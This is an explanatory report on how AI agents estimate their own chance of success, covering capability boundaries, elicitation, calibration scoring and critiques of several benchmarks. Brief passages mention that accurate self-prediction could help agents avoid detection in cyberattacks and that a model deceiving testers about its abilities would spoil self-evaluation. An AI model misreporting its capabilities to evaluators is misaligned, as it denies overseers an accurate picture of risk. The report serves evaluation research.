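# Can AI agents find the limits of their own capabilities, and what can tests of this forecast about future models?

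## What is an agent's capability boundary, and what would it mean to probe it?

The capability boundary of an artificial intelligence (AI) agent is the range of tasks over which its chance of success, under stated conditions, falls from high to low. The agent almost always completes tasks on one side of this range and almost never completes those on the other. Testers look for the boundary by running the agent on many tasks and counting its successes. The agent may also be able to find the boundary itself, either by estimating its chances before it starts a task or by trying things out and learning from the results.

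Whether an agent can predict its own failures matters when a failed attempt has consequences. A programmer who hands a bug to an agent would like to know beforehand whether the fix is likely to work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) borrows from aviation and nuclear engineering the principle that a system should recognise when it is likely to fail, and treats this as a part of reliability separate from raw skill. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?* (Barkan, Black and Sourbut, 2025) points out that a failed action in a cyberattack can give the attacker away, so an agent that can predict its own failures has more potential for misuse.

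### Agents, scaffolds and elicitation

An agent is a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT or Claude, that works through a task in many steps, using tools such as a code runner or a web browser. Lassiter and Bent (2026), in *Defining AI Agents*, find no standard definition of the word and note that leading companies emphasize different things. OpenAI writes of "systems that independently accomplish tasks on your behalf", while Anthropic writes of models that "dynamically direct their own processes and tool usage". This loose usage makes testing harder, because a system that calls one tool and a system that pursues a goal over hundreds of steps may both be called agents and have very different limits.

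The scaffold is the software around the model that gives it tools, memory and instructions. It also runs the loop: the model writes an action, the scaffold carries it out and returns the result, and the model chooses the next action. An early experiment by METR (2024), a nonprofit that measures what AI agents can do, shows how much a score depends on things other than the underlying model. METR ran versions of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, on 195 tasks that ranged from programming puzzles to repairing a broken server. With only its initial training on text, GPT-4 succeeded 5% of the time in a simple scaffold. After OpenAI trained it further to follow instructions, it reached 30% in the same scaffold. METR then added better tools and a second model that picked the best of eight candidate actions at every step. The success rate rose to 38%, though this last gain was not statistically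 significant. Two open-source scaffolds available at the time did noticeably worse than METR's simple one with the same model.

Elicitation is the effort to draw out a model's full ability through prompts, tools, computing budget or further training. *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, from the British government's AI Security Institute (AISI), reports that such techniques can improve performance as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. METR (2024) asked testers to ensure that a model had at least basic training in tool use and the best available scaffold, in guidelines it called "somewhat informed and reasoned guesses".

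The reason for all this trouble is that a success proves the agent can do the task, while a failure may prove only that nobody set the agent up properly. Testers who worry about danger want to know the most an agent can do, so Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* defines a capability evaluation as something that gives an upper bound on the score a model will achieve. It describes how well elicitation provides this bound as "a messy empirical question".

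### A band of tasks

For a given model, scaffold and budget of time, money or tokens (the word fragments that models read and write), every task has some probability of success, p. The agent's capability boundary consists of the tasks where p is close to neither 0 nor 1. The exact cutoffs, such as 10% and 90% or 20% and 80%, are a matter of convention. Measures often reduce this range to its midpoint. The time horizon, for example, is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that an agent completes half the time. But length is only one way to order tasks, and an agent may fail at a short task and succeed at a longer one.

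The width of the band matters as much as its position. Rabanser and colleagues propose measuring it by running each task several times, taking the observed success rate p, and computing (2p − 1)². The result is 1 for a task that always goes the same way and 0 for a task that succeeds half the time. Suppose two agents each have an overall success rate of 50%. The first always completes the same half of the tasks and always fails the other half, so its average score is 1. The second has an even chance on every task and scores 0. The first agent's outcomes are perfectly predictable in principle, if anyone can learn which tasks it completes. The second agent could not improve on a forecast of 50% for each task however well it knew itself, so some failures to predict success don't reflect a lack of self-knowledge.

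An agent's capability boundary also depends on how testers score repeated attempts. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues, 2026) gives a model five attempts at each question. It counts an open-ended mathematics question as solvable if any of the five answers is right, but requires at least three right answers for multiple-choice science, where guessing helps. A question that the model gets right on 20% of attempts has a 67% chance of counting as solvable if one right answer is enough (1 − 0.8⁵), and about a 6% chance if three are required.

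Budgets and instructions have similar effects, though an agent may not use all of its budget. *Knowing is not enough; we must apply* (2026) found that when agents were given more resources, they used more in absolute terms but a smaller share of what they had. *Agents Are Systems, Not Models* (2026) found that the information supplied with a task had the largest effect on performance, and that supplying more of it also brought agents' predicted scores closer to their actual ones. Teaching a model about its limits can also change them. When Yang and colleagues fine-tuned models to output "solve" or "delegate" for each question, the models kept on average only about a third of their original performance in mathematics. Reinforcement learning, which rewards correct decisions, left that performance intact. A claim that a model cannot do X is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold,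 the budget and the effort put into elicitation. An agent asked about its own boundary needs the same information.

### Describing, predicting and self-testing

An agent "knowing its limits" can refer to three abilities, and an agent may have one without the others. The first is describing its limits in general, such as how good it is at programming or how it compares with other models. The second is estimating the probability that it will succeed at a particular task, such as fixing a specific bug in a given codebase with given tools. The third is testing itself by choosing or inventing tasks, attempting them and using the results to revise an estimate of its own abilities.

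An agent might know that it completes 40% of a certain kind of task without knowing which 40%, so it would estimate its overall success rate accurately but predict individual results badly. Another might distinguish easy tasks from hard ones well but greatly overestimate its general level. An agent with no prior self-knowledge could still learn by testing itself. However, it would learn little from tasks far from the boundary, because it would pass nearly all of them or fail nearly all of them, and it would draw the wrong conclusion if it marked its own failed work as correct. In quick experiments from December 2026, Variengien (2026), in *LLMs don’t know who they are*, found that Claude Fable 5.2, among the strongest public models, and Haiku 5.5, from the bottom of the same company's range, gave similar estimates of their own general capability. Models that were free to test themselves barely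 revised such estimates.

In-advance confidence is the chance of success that an agent states before it attempts a task. Confidence stated during or after the attempt can also take the work itself into account, and it is used for other purposes, such as deciding whether to stop or call in a human reviewer.

### From "I know" to "I succeed"

Much of this vocabulary goes back to *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, by Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues at Anthropic (2022). They studied models of up to 52 billion parameters that answered questions but did not act, and distinguished two probabilities that a model can give. P(True) is the probability it gives that an answer it has already proposed is correct. P(IK), for "I know", is the probability it gives, before proposing an answer, that it will answer a question correctly. P(IK) concerns the model, because different models can answer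 different questions, while P(True) concerns a fact about the world, such as whether George Washington was the first president, which is the same for every model.

To get a target for P(IK), Kadavath and colleagues had the model answer each question 30 times, with some randomness in its choice of words. If 20 answers were right and 10 wrong, the question went into the training data 20 times labelled "I know" and 10 times labelled "I don't know". The model thus learned to estimate how often it would answer correctly. But a high success rate need not reflect knowledge, as the researcher Owain Evans pointed out to them. A model asked to name a non-prime number between 1 and 100 will be right about three times in four if it picks at random.

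After training on trivia, the largest model could separate new trivia questions it would get right from those it would get wrong, scoring 0.86 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. On unfamiliar kinds of question, its ranking was still better than chance, with scores from 0.93 for arithmetic down to 0.61 for completing stories, but its probabilities often didn't match how often it was right. P(IK) also changed when the model was given relevant material. For an obscure question about which state founded a rodeo hall of fame in 2013, it rose from 18% to 78% when the researchers put the relevant Wikipedia article before the question, even though the training had used only questions without such material. A scaffold does something similar on a larger scale when it gives an agent a web browser.

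Kadavath and colleagues recognized that their model might have learned only how hard questions are in general, and nothing about itself. They therefore took two models of equal size but with different training data and looked at the questions that only one of the two answered correctly. Each model's average P(IK) was about six percentage points higher on the questions it had answered correctly than on those the other had (0.46 against 0.41 for one model, 0.48 against 0.41 for the other). This was some evidence of privileged access, meaning information a model has about itself that an outside observer could not get from the task alone. But the effect was small compared with the models' overall success at prediction, most of which a good judge of trivia questions could presumably have matched.

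Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence*, carried the idea over to agents. Their P(IS), for "I succeed", is the probability that an agent built on model M succeeds on task t, given the information I at hand when someone asks for the estimate:

P(IS) = P(agent built on M succeeds on t | I)

The information may be only the task description, or it may include partial or completed work. The "I" in "I succeed" is slightly imprecise, because the agent that makes the estimate and the agent that does the work share a model but may have different instructions and tools.

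It is harder for a model to predict whether it will complete a task than whether it will answer a question correctly, because small errors in estimating its reliability compound over many steps. Suppose a task takes 50 independent steps and each must go right. The agent succeeds 61% of the time if it is 99% reliable per step, but only 36% of the time if it is 98% reliable. Misjudging per-step reliability by one percentage point therefore shifts the predicted success rate by about 25 points. Real agents can notice and repair mistakes, so this example exaggerates the effect, but they must then also predict how well they will recover.

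### Two questions about the future

One forecast we might make from tests of current agents is whether later agents will judge their own limits better. Barkan and colleagues found every model in their late 2025 tests overconfident. They argued that this limited some of the risks from AI at the time, but warned that calibration "could improve rapidly in future AI models".

The other forecast concerns capabilities in general, and whether tests of present agents show what later agents will be able to do. The agent needs no self-knowledge for this, because outsiders do the measuring and extrapolating. METR ran its GPT-4 experiment with this forecast in mind. A developer that tests a model today has to decide how much safety margin to leave for improvements that better scaffolds or further training will bring before the next test. AISI goes further and suggests using elicitation to forecast, since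 a present model with every available aid may be a cheap proxy for a later one. The reported equivalence between such aids and five to twenty times the training compute makes this somewhat plausible, but it doesn't show that the aids and the extra training would improve performance on the same tasks.

The answers could differ. Agents might become excellent at judging their own abilities while those abilities jumped in ways no earlier test had indicated, or forecasters might extrapolate accurately from agents that have no idea what they can do. Still, better self-assessment would help forecasters, because an agent that reported its limits accurately would let testers concentrate their expensive runs on the tasks it was unsure about. The testers would have to trust the agent's report, and Kadavath and colleagues cautioned in 2022 that intentional deception would disrupt any simple trend in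 honest self-evaluation.

### Scoring an agent's predictions

Suppose an agent is given ten tasks. It estimates a 90% chance of completing each of five tasks and completes three of them. It estimates a 60% chance for each of the other five and completes one. Ten tasks are far too few for a real test, but they can show how the standard measures work and why their results can differ.

Overconfidence is average predicted success minus the actual success rate. The average prediction is 0.75 and the success rate is 0.40, so overconfidence is 0.35. Agents tend to be overconfident.

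Calibration is the match between stated probabilities and observed frequencies. A well-calibrated agent completes 70% of the tasks to which it gives a 70% chance of success. The usual summary is expected calibration error (ECE). To compute it, the tester groups predictions into bins by stated confidence, finds the absolute difference between average confidence and success rate in each bin, and averages these gaps, weighted by the number of tasks in each bin. The gaps here are 0.30 (90% against 60%) and 0.40 (60% against 20%), which gives an ECE of 0.35. This equals the agent's average overconfidence only because confidence exceeds the success rate in both bins. The choice of bins can change the ECE considerably. Kadavath and colleagues used ten bins with equal numbers of predictions. With ten tasks, that method would put one task in each bin and raise the same agent's ECE to 0.49.

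The Brier score avoids bins. It is the average squared distance between the stated probability p and the outcome y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

Brier score = (1/N) Σ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

A lower Brier score is better. Three successes at 90% contribute 0.01 each, two failures at 90% contribute 0.81 each, the success at 60% contributes 0.16, and the four failures at 60% contribute 0.36 each. The sum is 3.25, and dividing by the ten predictions gives a Brier score of 0.325. This is a "proper" scoring rule, which means an agent gets its best expected score by stating the probability it actually believes.

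Discrimination is an agent's ability to give higher probabilities to tasks it will complete than to tasks it will fail. It is measured by AUROC (the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is how often a randomly chosen success had a higher stated probability than a randomly chosen failure. Four successes and six failures make 24 pairs. In this example, the success has the higher probability in 12 pairs and the lower in 2, and the other 10 are ties. *Agentic Self-Awareness* (2026) uses the usual method of giving each tie half credit, so AUROC is (12 + 5)/24, or about 0.71. The formula printed by Rabanser and colleagues gives no credit for ties, so the same agent would score 12/24, or 0.50, which would look no better than chance. Agents that favour round numbers produce many ties, so anyone comparing AUROC across papers has to check how each one handles them.

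The table compares the agent with three other ways of predicting the same ten outcomes.

| Stated chance (first five tasks / other five) | Overconfidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% / 60% | 0.35 | 0.35 | 0.325 | 0.71 |
| 40% / 40% | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.50 |
| 60% / 20% | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.71 |
| 30% / 50% | 0 | 0.30 | 0.29 | 0.29 |

An agent that says 40% every time gets a better Brier score than the original agent, 0.24 against 0.325, even though it can't tell one task from another. The original agent's forecasts do separate easier tasks from harder ones, which improves its score by 0.04, but they are too high, which worsens it by 0.125. An agent that says 60% and 20% separates the tasks equally well without the inflation. An agent whose average forecast is exactly right has an overconfidence of zero, but it can still give higher probabilities to the tasks it is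 less likely to complete, as the last row shows.

Real results can mislead in a similar way. Yang and colleagues describe a model that chose to solve 82.4% of mathematics questions itself and could solve 81.8%. The two rates nearly match, but only 79.0% of its individual decisions were correct, fewer than if it had attempted every question.

Inflated probabilities are easier to correct than a failure to distinguish likely successes from likely failures. With enough past outcomes, a tester can fit a curve that lowers or spreads out an agent's stated probabilities without changing their order, as *EmbodiedMonitor* (2026) does for agents that act in physical or simulated surroundings. Such a curve would lower the example's 90% and 60% to 60% and 20%, but it couldn't rank tasks for an agent that gives them all the same probability. In one of Barkan and colleagues' experiments, a model could accept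 or decline jobs that paid a dollar for success and cost a dollar for failure, so a job was worth accepting only if the chance of success was above 50%. Under those terms, the original agent in the example would accept all ten tasks and lose two dollars. With its probabilities corrected to 60% and 20%, it would accept only the first five and earn a dollar. The agent that always says 40% would decline every task and break even.

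## How is a test of an agent's knowledge of its limits built?

In the ten-task example, testers had already chosen the tasks, found out which ones the agent could complete and obtained an estimate for each. Each step can be done in several ways, and the choice of method can change how well the same agent appears to know its limits.

### Choosing the tasks

A useful test needs plenty of tasks that the agent can do and plenty that it can't. If every task is easy, an agent that always predicts success will be right even if it knows nothing about its own abilities, as will one that always predicts failure if every task is impossible. Preferably, many of the tasks should be near the limit of the agent's abilities, where either habit is wrong about half the time.

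Kaddour and colleagues drew 100 tasks at random from SWE-bench Pro, a collection of software repairs that involve about four files on average. GPT-5.2-Codex, an OpenAI coding model, completed 35 of them. Even with this reasonable mix of successes and failures, the 95% confidence interval for the AUROC of its in-advance estimates ran from 0.50, which is chance, to 0.75. A hundred tasks are too few to show reliably which of two agents ranks tasks better, though they can reveal that an agent is badly overconfident.

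In their experiment with paid contracts, Barkan and colleagues selected Python problems so that the model had a 50% chance of solving each one. Accepting every contract and declining every contract would both earn nothing on average, so a model could profit only by telling which problems it could solve. They tested two models on a slightly modified set because those models came out after the team had built the original.

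However, balancing successes and failures can distort the measure of overconfidence. Suppose an agent gives every task an 80% chance of success, and completes 80 of 100 tasks in its usual work. If a tester keeps all 20 failures but only 20 of the successes, the agent's average prediction is still 80% but its success rate falls to 50%. The agent now appears overconfident by 0.30, entirely because of the selection. Dropping successes at random doesn't change AUROC on average, because AUROC depends only on how the agent ranks successes against failures. A balanced test is therefore better at measuring discrimination than at showing how overconfident an agent would be in ordinary use.

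Mixing questions of widely varying difficulty can also make a model's crude knowledge of its limits look precise. Yang and colleagues combined school-level word problems with competition mathematics, so a model could do well just by recognizing which collection a question came from. To check for this, they shuffled each model's decisions among the questions within each collection and scored them again. The real decisions scored 3 to 10 percentage points higher than the shuffled ones on the study's main measure, so the models they had trained were responding to more than the source.

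### Finding out what the agent can do

An agent may complete a task on one attempt and fail it on the next, so testers run it several times and apply a rule. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least k successes in n attempts is

P(at least k of n) = Σ C(n, j) pʲ (1 − p)ⁿ⁻ʲ, summed from j = k to n

where C(n, j) is the number of ways to choose j attempts out of n. The table shows how often a task would count as solvable under three rules with five attempts.

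| Chance of success per attempt | Any of five correct | At least three of five | All five correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 23% | 0.1% | under 0.1% |
| 20% | 67% | 6% | under 0.1% |
| 50% | 97% | 50% | 3% |
| 80% | over 99.9% | 94% | 33% |

We can treat the boundary as the per-attempt success rate at which a task has an even chance of counting as solvable. That rate is 13% under the loosest rule, 50% under the middle one and 87% under the strictest. If an agent says it can't do a task that it has a 20% chance of solving on each attempt, the same answer would usually be wrong under the loosest rule and usually right under the other two.

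How many attempts must succeed for a task to count as within an agent's ability depends on how the agent will be used. One success is enough for a user who can easily check answers and try again, but an agent sending an email gets only one attempt. Requiring more successes also reduces the credit given for lucky guesses. A model that picks at random among four options has a 76% chance of getting at least one of five attempts right, but only a 10% chance of getting at least three right.

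Results from five attempts are also noisy. If an agent solves a task 20% of the time, two separate rounds of five attempts would give the task different labels 44% of the time under the any-correct rule. A tester can reduce the noise by recording the success rate instead of a label and by making more attempts. The standard error of that success rate is about 18 percentage points with five attempts and 7 with 32, the number Yang and colleagues used for one comparison on programming problems. But the tasks Kaddour and colleagues used could take an agent about 15 minutes each, so five attempts at all 100 could take up to 125 hours for every model.

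### When to ask, and what the agent may see

A tester can ask for an estimate before, during or after the work. Kaddour and colleagues did all of these with the same model, changing what it could see:

- Before the work, the agent could read the task description and the code, but couldn't run or change anything.
- During the work, it saw what another agent had done after 25%, 50% and 75% of the steps.
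- After the work, it saw the proposed fix and could explore the code with the fix in place. In one version the researchers asked whether the fix was correct, and in another they told the agent to look for bugs first.

These estimates test different abilities. Judging a finished fix is partly code review, so an agent might do it well without being able to predict which fixes it would get right.

The same model did the work and gave the estimates, so differences between the estimates came from the information and the wording, not from differences in capability. But this design can't detect anything the working agent knew but didn't leave in the record. The results also depend on how the question is worded, since asking the model to look for bugs lowered overconfidence by up to 15 percentage points.

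Barkan and colleagues gave each agent up to 70 tool calls to repair a piece of software, and after every call asked it how likely it was to succeed within that limit. This produces a much finer record than three checkpoints. It also works while the agent is running, whereas a tester can't tell when 25% of the steps are done until the run ends. But repeated questions could change how the agent works if they stay in its conversation, for example by prompting it to check its progress more often.

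### Probabilities, choices and bets

A stated probability gives the tester the most information, because it allows all the measures in the ten-task example. But the number may not reflect the model's own assessment of the task, since the model may just produce the sort of figure that people usually give. In tests by Kaddour and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro, a Google model from late 2025, gave an average estimate of 99% before attempting the tasks, which left almost no room to rank one task above another.

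Yang and colleagues had models choose between solving a task and delegating it. This is closer to a real decision, but it doesn't show how low a model's estimated chance of success must be before it delegates. A model that delegates might put its chances at 10% or at 60%, and delegating could be reasonable in either case unless the tester states the penalty for it. Models may also make the same choice every time. Before any training in self-assessment, Qwen3-1.7B, a small open model, chose to solve nearly all of 722 programming problems.

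Accuracy overstates how well a model knows its limits if the model always chooses "solve". If 56% of the problems are solvable, that model is right 56% of the time. Yang and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which is the average of the F1 scores for "solve" and "delegate". Each F1 score combines how often the model is right when it makes that choice with how many of the cases that call for it the model finds. A model that always chooses "solve" would get 0.72 for "solve" and 0 for "delegate", so its macro-F1 would be 0.36, the same as Qwen3-1.7B's score.

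A bet makes the threshold explicit. If success pays G and failure costs L, accepting is worthwhile when

pG − (1 − p)L > 0, or p > L/(G + L)

The threshold in the earlier example is 50% because the stakes are equal. If success pays a dollar but failure costs three, the threshold rises to 75%. A tester could vary the stakes and work out an agent's estimate from its choices alone, but only if the agent is simply trying to maximize its average profit. Barkan and colleagues kept the stakes equal and also asked the models for their probability of success. The models' choices were broadly consistent with the probabilities they gave, which is some evidence that those probabilities reflect what guides their decisions.

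Tests that use bets can also mislead, because caution can look like self-knowledge. A model may accept fewer contracts without choosing them any better. After seeing their earlier failures, several models accepted far fewer contracts, although their stated chances of success fell only a little. Barkan and colleagues attribute this to risk aversion.

### Keeping the agent from solving the task first

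An agent's estimate of whether it can do a task is a prediction only if the agent hasn't already done the task. Reasoning models write out a long chain of thought, often hidden from the user, before they reply. If someone asks such a model whether it could write a short Python function, it may write the function in its chain of thought, check it, and then report a high chance of success. That would show that it can judge an answer it has already written, which is a different skill from predicting success beforehand.

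For short tasks, Barkan and colleagues prevented this by setting the models' reasoning allowance to zero. They describe this as a significant limitation because it tests reasoning models without the reasoning that makes them useful. In their longer experiment, they left reasoning on and relied on the tasks to prevent the problem, since an agent could complete them only by opening files and running code over many steps. Kaddour and colleagues blocked agents from running code or changing files before giving their estimates. The agents could still read the code and draft a fix in their reasoning, but they couldn't test it.

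Yang and colleagues had models write a short explanation before choosing whether to solve a task or delegate it. In one setting the explanations averaged about 151 tokens, so they could have contained a short solution. Models performed similarly when they gave the decision first and the explanation afterwards, so they didn't seem to need the written explanation to make the choice.

These precautions restrict what the model writes or does, but not what it computes internally before the first word of its reply. The more a model can work out without writing, the less sure a tester can be that its estimate was a forecast. This problem is worst for short questions, and a test that was sound for one generation of models may not be for the next. Longer tasks are less affected, because a model can't work out internally what a program will return when run on an unfamiliar system, but they cost more,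 so testers get fewer results.

### Retesting after training

Training a model to assess itself can also change which questions it can solve, so testers have to measure its abilities again afterwards. Suppose a model can solve 60 of 100 questions and learns to say exactly which ones, but the training damages its skills so that it can now solve only 20 of those 60. Its self-assessment would look perfect if scored against labels from before the training, but it would be wrong about 40 questions.

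Yang and colleagues avoided this by running every trained model on the questions again, with the same number of attempts and the same rule. As in the example, one of their training methods made a model match its original labels better and better while its ability declined.

A retest also needs an estimate of its own noise. After reinforcement learning, an average of 4.5% of the labels changed across eight mathematics and programming settings, but the researchers calculated that measuring an unchanged model twice would produce 5.4% disagreement. Such a test can rule out a large shift in the boundary but not a small one, and it can't show that a particular question moved from one side to the other. A change of scaffold requires the same retest.

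### KAware: when does an agent need its tools?

*From Knowing to Acting* (Li, Yue and colleagues, 2026) examines a limit that matters especially for agents, the boundary between what a model can do alone and what requires a tool. A model asked for the capital of France and today's weather there should answer the first part from memory and look up the second. The paper's dataset, KAware, contains 1,076 tasks, of which 310 require tools throughout, 398 require none, and 368 have parts of each kind.

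To build the test, the researchers first sorted tools into external and internal. A tool counts as external if it meets any of six criteria: it changes something in the world, reads private data, needs current information, handles an unusual medium such as video, does heavy computation, or processes more data than fits in a model's input. All other tools, such as those for translation or summarizing, count as internal. Two language models applied the criteria, and the researchers kept only the labels on which both agreed. Human annotators checked 400 tools and agreed with the labels about 90% of the time. A language model then wrote tasks around combinations of tools. The researchers gave each task to GPT-5, OpenAI's leading model of August 2025, along with the necessary tools and a plan of how the parts fitted together, and discarded any task the model failed.

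They then tested each model in two ways. In the "knowing" test, the model saw the task and a list of tools and had to mark each tool as necessary or unnecessary without doing the task. In the "acting" test, it simply received the task with the tools available, and the researchers recorded which ones it called. They scored both by the overlap between the model's set of tools X and the correct set T:

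J(X, T) = |X ∩ T| / |X ∪ T|

If a task needs only a weather tool and the model calls both the weather tool and an encyclopedia, it scores 1/2. If a task needs no tools, the model scores 1 if it calls none and 0 if it calls any. The combined score is the harmonic mean of the two averages, which is low if either is low.

Li and colleagues tested 18 models from late 2024 to the first half of 2026. On tasks that required tools throughout, all of them scored at least 96% for knowing. The models almost never named an unnecessary tool on these tasks, which suggests that the list offered few or none. If so, a model that marked everything as necessary would have scored just as well. Tasks that required no tools were much harder for the models to judge, as these results for six of them show.

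| Model | Correctly said no tool was needed | Used no tools | Passed the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94% | 59% | 61% |
| GPT-5.5 | 68% | 33% | 87% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 45% | 14% | 96% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 37% | 41% | 59% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 33% | 17% | 83% |
| Qwen3-Max | 13% | 19% | 96% |

The comparison between the first two columns is the most useful part of the design. GPT-5 nearly always recognized that it needed no tools, yet used them on about four tasks in ten. Questions alone would not have revealed this, and behaviour alone would have suggested that GPT-5 didn't know the tools were unnecessary. GPT-5 had the highest combined score over all three kinds of task, 70 out of 100, and the newer GPT-5.5 scored 66. Li and colleagues conclude that current agents have limited self-awareness.

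The design doesn't fully support that conclusion. The criteria set the same boundary for every model, regardless of what each can do. A model loses points for calling a translation tool even if it translates badly, and for saying it can do a heavy calculation without a tool even if it can do so reliably. So KAware can't distinguish a model that misjudges its own abilities from one whose abilities differ from the standard. The researchers accept that the boundary will move as models improve and plan to update the labels. Tasks stayed in the set only if GPT-5 completed them, so KAware also provides little evidence about work that is too hard for an agent even with the right tools.

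Using an unnecessary tool doesn't prove a lack of self-knowledge either, because the acting test did not penalise tool calls. A model might know the answer and check it anyway. The pass rates suggest that checking may have helped. On the tasks that supposedly needed no tools, seven models used none more than 40% of the time, and six of those seven passed only about 60% of the tasks. Ten of the other eleven models passed at least 83%. Either the tools were useful, or GPT-4.1, the model that graded the work, favoured answers backed by tool results.

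### AwarenessBench: does a model know what it knows?

*AwarenessBench* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models from March 2024 to August 2025 on 15 abilities that it groups under awareness, from planning to understanding social cues. Overall scores ranged from 45.8 to 66.1 out of 100, with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro at the top. One of the 15 tests, on the limits of a model's knowledge, uses 453 questions from GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and Humanity's Last Exam, a harder set. The researchers expected this mix to produce both confident and doubtful replies.

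The model first answers a question. In a separate step, it sees the question again and says "yes" or "no" to whether it can answer it correctly. The researchers repeat this five times per question. A model gets credit for saying "yes" when its answer was right and "no" when its answer was wrong:

score = (right answers with "yes" + wrong answers with "no") / all answers

Unlike KAware, this test compares each model with its own results. But the score depends on a model's general tendency to say "yes" or "no" as well as on its knowledge of its limits. If a model answers 30% of the questions correctly, it would score 70% by always saying "no", 30% by always saying "yes" and 50% by tossing a coin. The paper lists a random baseline of 20.2%, which is too low for a yes-or-no judgment. The models' scores appear to run from 24% for Claude 3 Haiku to 66% for Gemini 2.5 Flash without reasoning. All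 18 models beat the listed baseline, but only five scored above the 50% expected from a coin toss, probably because the others said "yes" to many questions they got wrong.

The same weakness complicates the comparison with people. Engineers, doctoral students and high-school students took a shorter version of the test that included 15 of these questions. Even the lowest-scoring group did far better than the median model on self-awareness overall. But a teenager who can answer hardly any graduate-level physics questions, and knows it, can score close to 100% by saying "no" every time. People also received a fixed score of 100% for recognizing their own writing, because all three participants in a pilot study had done so perfectly.

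The timing of the question is also unclear. The paper describes the second step in one place as a separate dialogue and in another as a further turn that refers to the "previous question". The test measures confidence after the fact if the model can see its earlier answer, and confidence in advance if it can't. Even in the second case, reasoning models could have solved the original question again before saying "yes" or "no", because Li and colleagues left them on a medium setting.

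For models without reasoning, the researchers turned off the randomness in word choice, so the five repetitions will mostly produce the same answer. This makes the score more stable but doesn't show whether the model would get the question right 20% or 80% of the time under normal settings. The test also involves no tools and only one step, so it can't show whether an agent would foresee a failure halfway through a long piece of work.

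## How well do agents predict their own success, and do they act on it?

Agents usually overestimate their chances of success by a wide margin. They tend to give only modestly higher estimates to tasks they will complete than to tasks they will fail. When they can choose whether to attempt a task, they mostly act in line with their estimates, so overestimating leads them to attempt tasks they will fail. The most detailed evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests show whether an attempt worked. Barkan and colleagues produced much of this evidence in late 2025, as did Kaddour and colleagues in early 2026.

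### Estimates for short programs

Barkan and colleagues began with BigCodeBench, a collection of 1,140 short Python tasks. They tested Meta's Llama, OpenAI's GPT and Anthropic's Claude models released in 2024 and 2025. They told each model to read a task without solving it and give its percentage chance of getting it right in one attempt. The prompt included a warning that predicting success and then failing would be a very serious mistake. The model then tried the task in a separate conversation.

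Every model predicted more successes than it achieved, despite the warning. Most also ranked the tasks by likelihood of success better than chance, but less overconfident models weren't consistently better at ranking. Claude was the only family in which overconfidence fell steadily as general capability rose, yet most Claude models ranked tasks worse than several Llama and GPT models did. The best model for estimating an overall success rate may therefore not be the best for deciding which tasks to delegate.

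### Learning from failed contracts

In the second experiment, the model received nine contract offers in a row. Each contract paid a dollar for success and deducted a dollar for failure. For each offer, the model stated its chance of success and then accepted or declined. If it accepted, it wrote the program and learned the result. Everything stayed in the conversation, so by the ninth offer the model could see up to eight earlier results.

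To build the offers, the researchers found 271 tasks that every model solved and 193 that every model failed. Solvable and unsolvable tasks can be arranged in a row of nine in 2⁹ = 512 ways. The researchers used each arrangement once and filled it with random tasks of the right kind, so half the offers at each position were solvable. Using only these tasks let them compare models on the same offers, but it left out every task that only some models could solve. A model could therefore do well by recognizing programs that are hard for language models in general, without knowing anything about itself in particular.

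A perfect predictor would accept half the contracts and earn an average of 50 cents per offer. GPT-4.1 accepted about as many contracts at the end as at the beginning, and its profit stayed close to zero. Claude Sonnet 3.5 became much more selective, accepting only about half of the offers by the fifth contract, and its profits rose. The other Sonnet models and GPT-4.5 also earned far more on the ninth contract than on the first, while Claude Opus 4 did worse than all the Sonnet models.

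It would be natural to conclude that Sonnet 3.5 had learned which tasks it could do. But its AUROC didn't improve at all, and the other models that became more profitable improved only slightly. They earned more mainly because they accepted fewer contracts. To see how this can happen, let a be the share of solvable contracts that a model accepts and b the share of unsolvable ones. Since half the contracts are solvable, the average profit per offer is

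profit = ½a − ½b = (a − b)/2

A model that accepts everything has a = b = 1 and earns nothing, however well its estimates rank the tasks. Suppose a model receives 100 offers and gives only two different estimates:

| Stated chance of success | Solvable contracts | Unsolvable contracts |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 35 | 15 |
| 70% | 15 | 35 |

The AUROC of these estimates is 0.70. If the model accepts every offer, it gains 50 dollars and loses 50. If several failures then make it cautious enough to accept only offers it rates at 90%, it gains 35 dollars and loses 15, for a profit of 20 cents per offer. Its AUROC is still 0.70. The estimates were useful from the start, but the model did not use them when it accepted every offer.

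### Rational choices from inflated estimates

In the example, the stakes are equal, so it is rational to accept any contract with an estimated chance of success above 50%. The model's estimates of 70% and 90% both justify accepting, but they are too high, averaging 80% when only half the contracts are solvable. Barkan and colleagues concluded that the real models behaved similarly, making decisions that were approximately rational given their estimated chances of success.

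They reached this conclusion in two steps. They first grouped the offers by how much money the model had at the time, and looked for the confidence threshold that best separated accepted contracts from declined ones. In every model, such thresholds correctly predicted nearly all the decisions. They then used the thresholds to work out how much each model seemed to value money. If u(w) is the value of having w dollars and p is the threshold at that point, the model should be indifferent between accepting and declining a contract with a stated chance of p:

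p · u(w + 1) + (1 − p) · u(w − 1) = u(w)

Suppose a model with no money accepts only contracts for which it estimates its chance of success at above 80%. Setting u(0) = 0 and u(1) = 1 gives u(−1) = −4, so losing a dollar counts four times as much as gaining one. All the models appeared averse to risk in this sense, whether they were ahead or behind.

The evidence for rationality comes almost entirely from the first step, because the second step was almost bound to show that the model prefers more money to less. Rearranging the equation gives u(w + 1) − u(w) = ((1 − p)/p) · (u(w) − u(w − 1)), so any threshold p strictly between 0 and 1 implies that preference. The first step is also a weak test for a model that accepts nearly every contract, because a low enough threshold will always fit its decisions.

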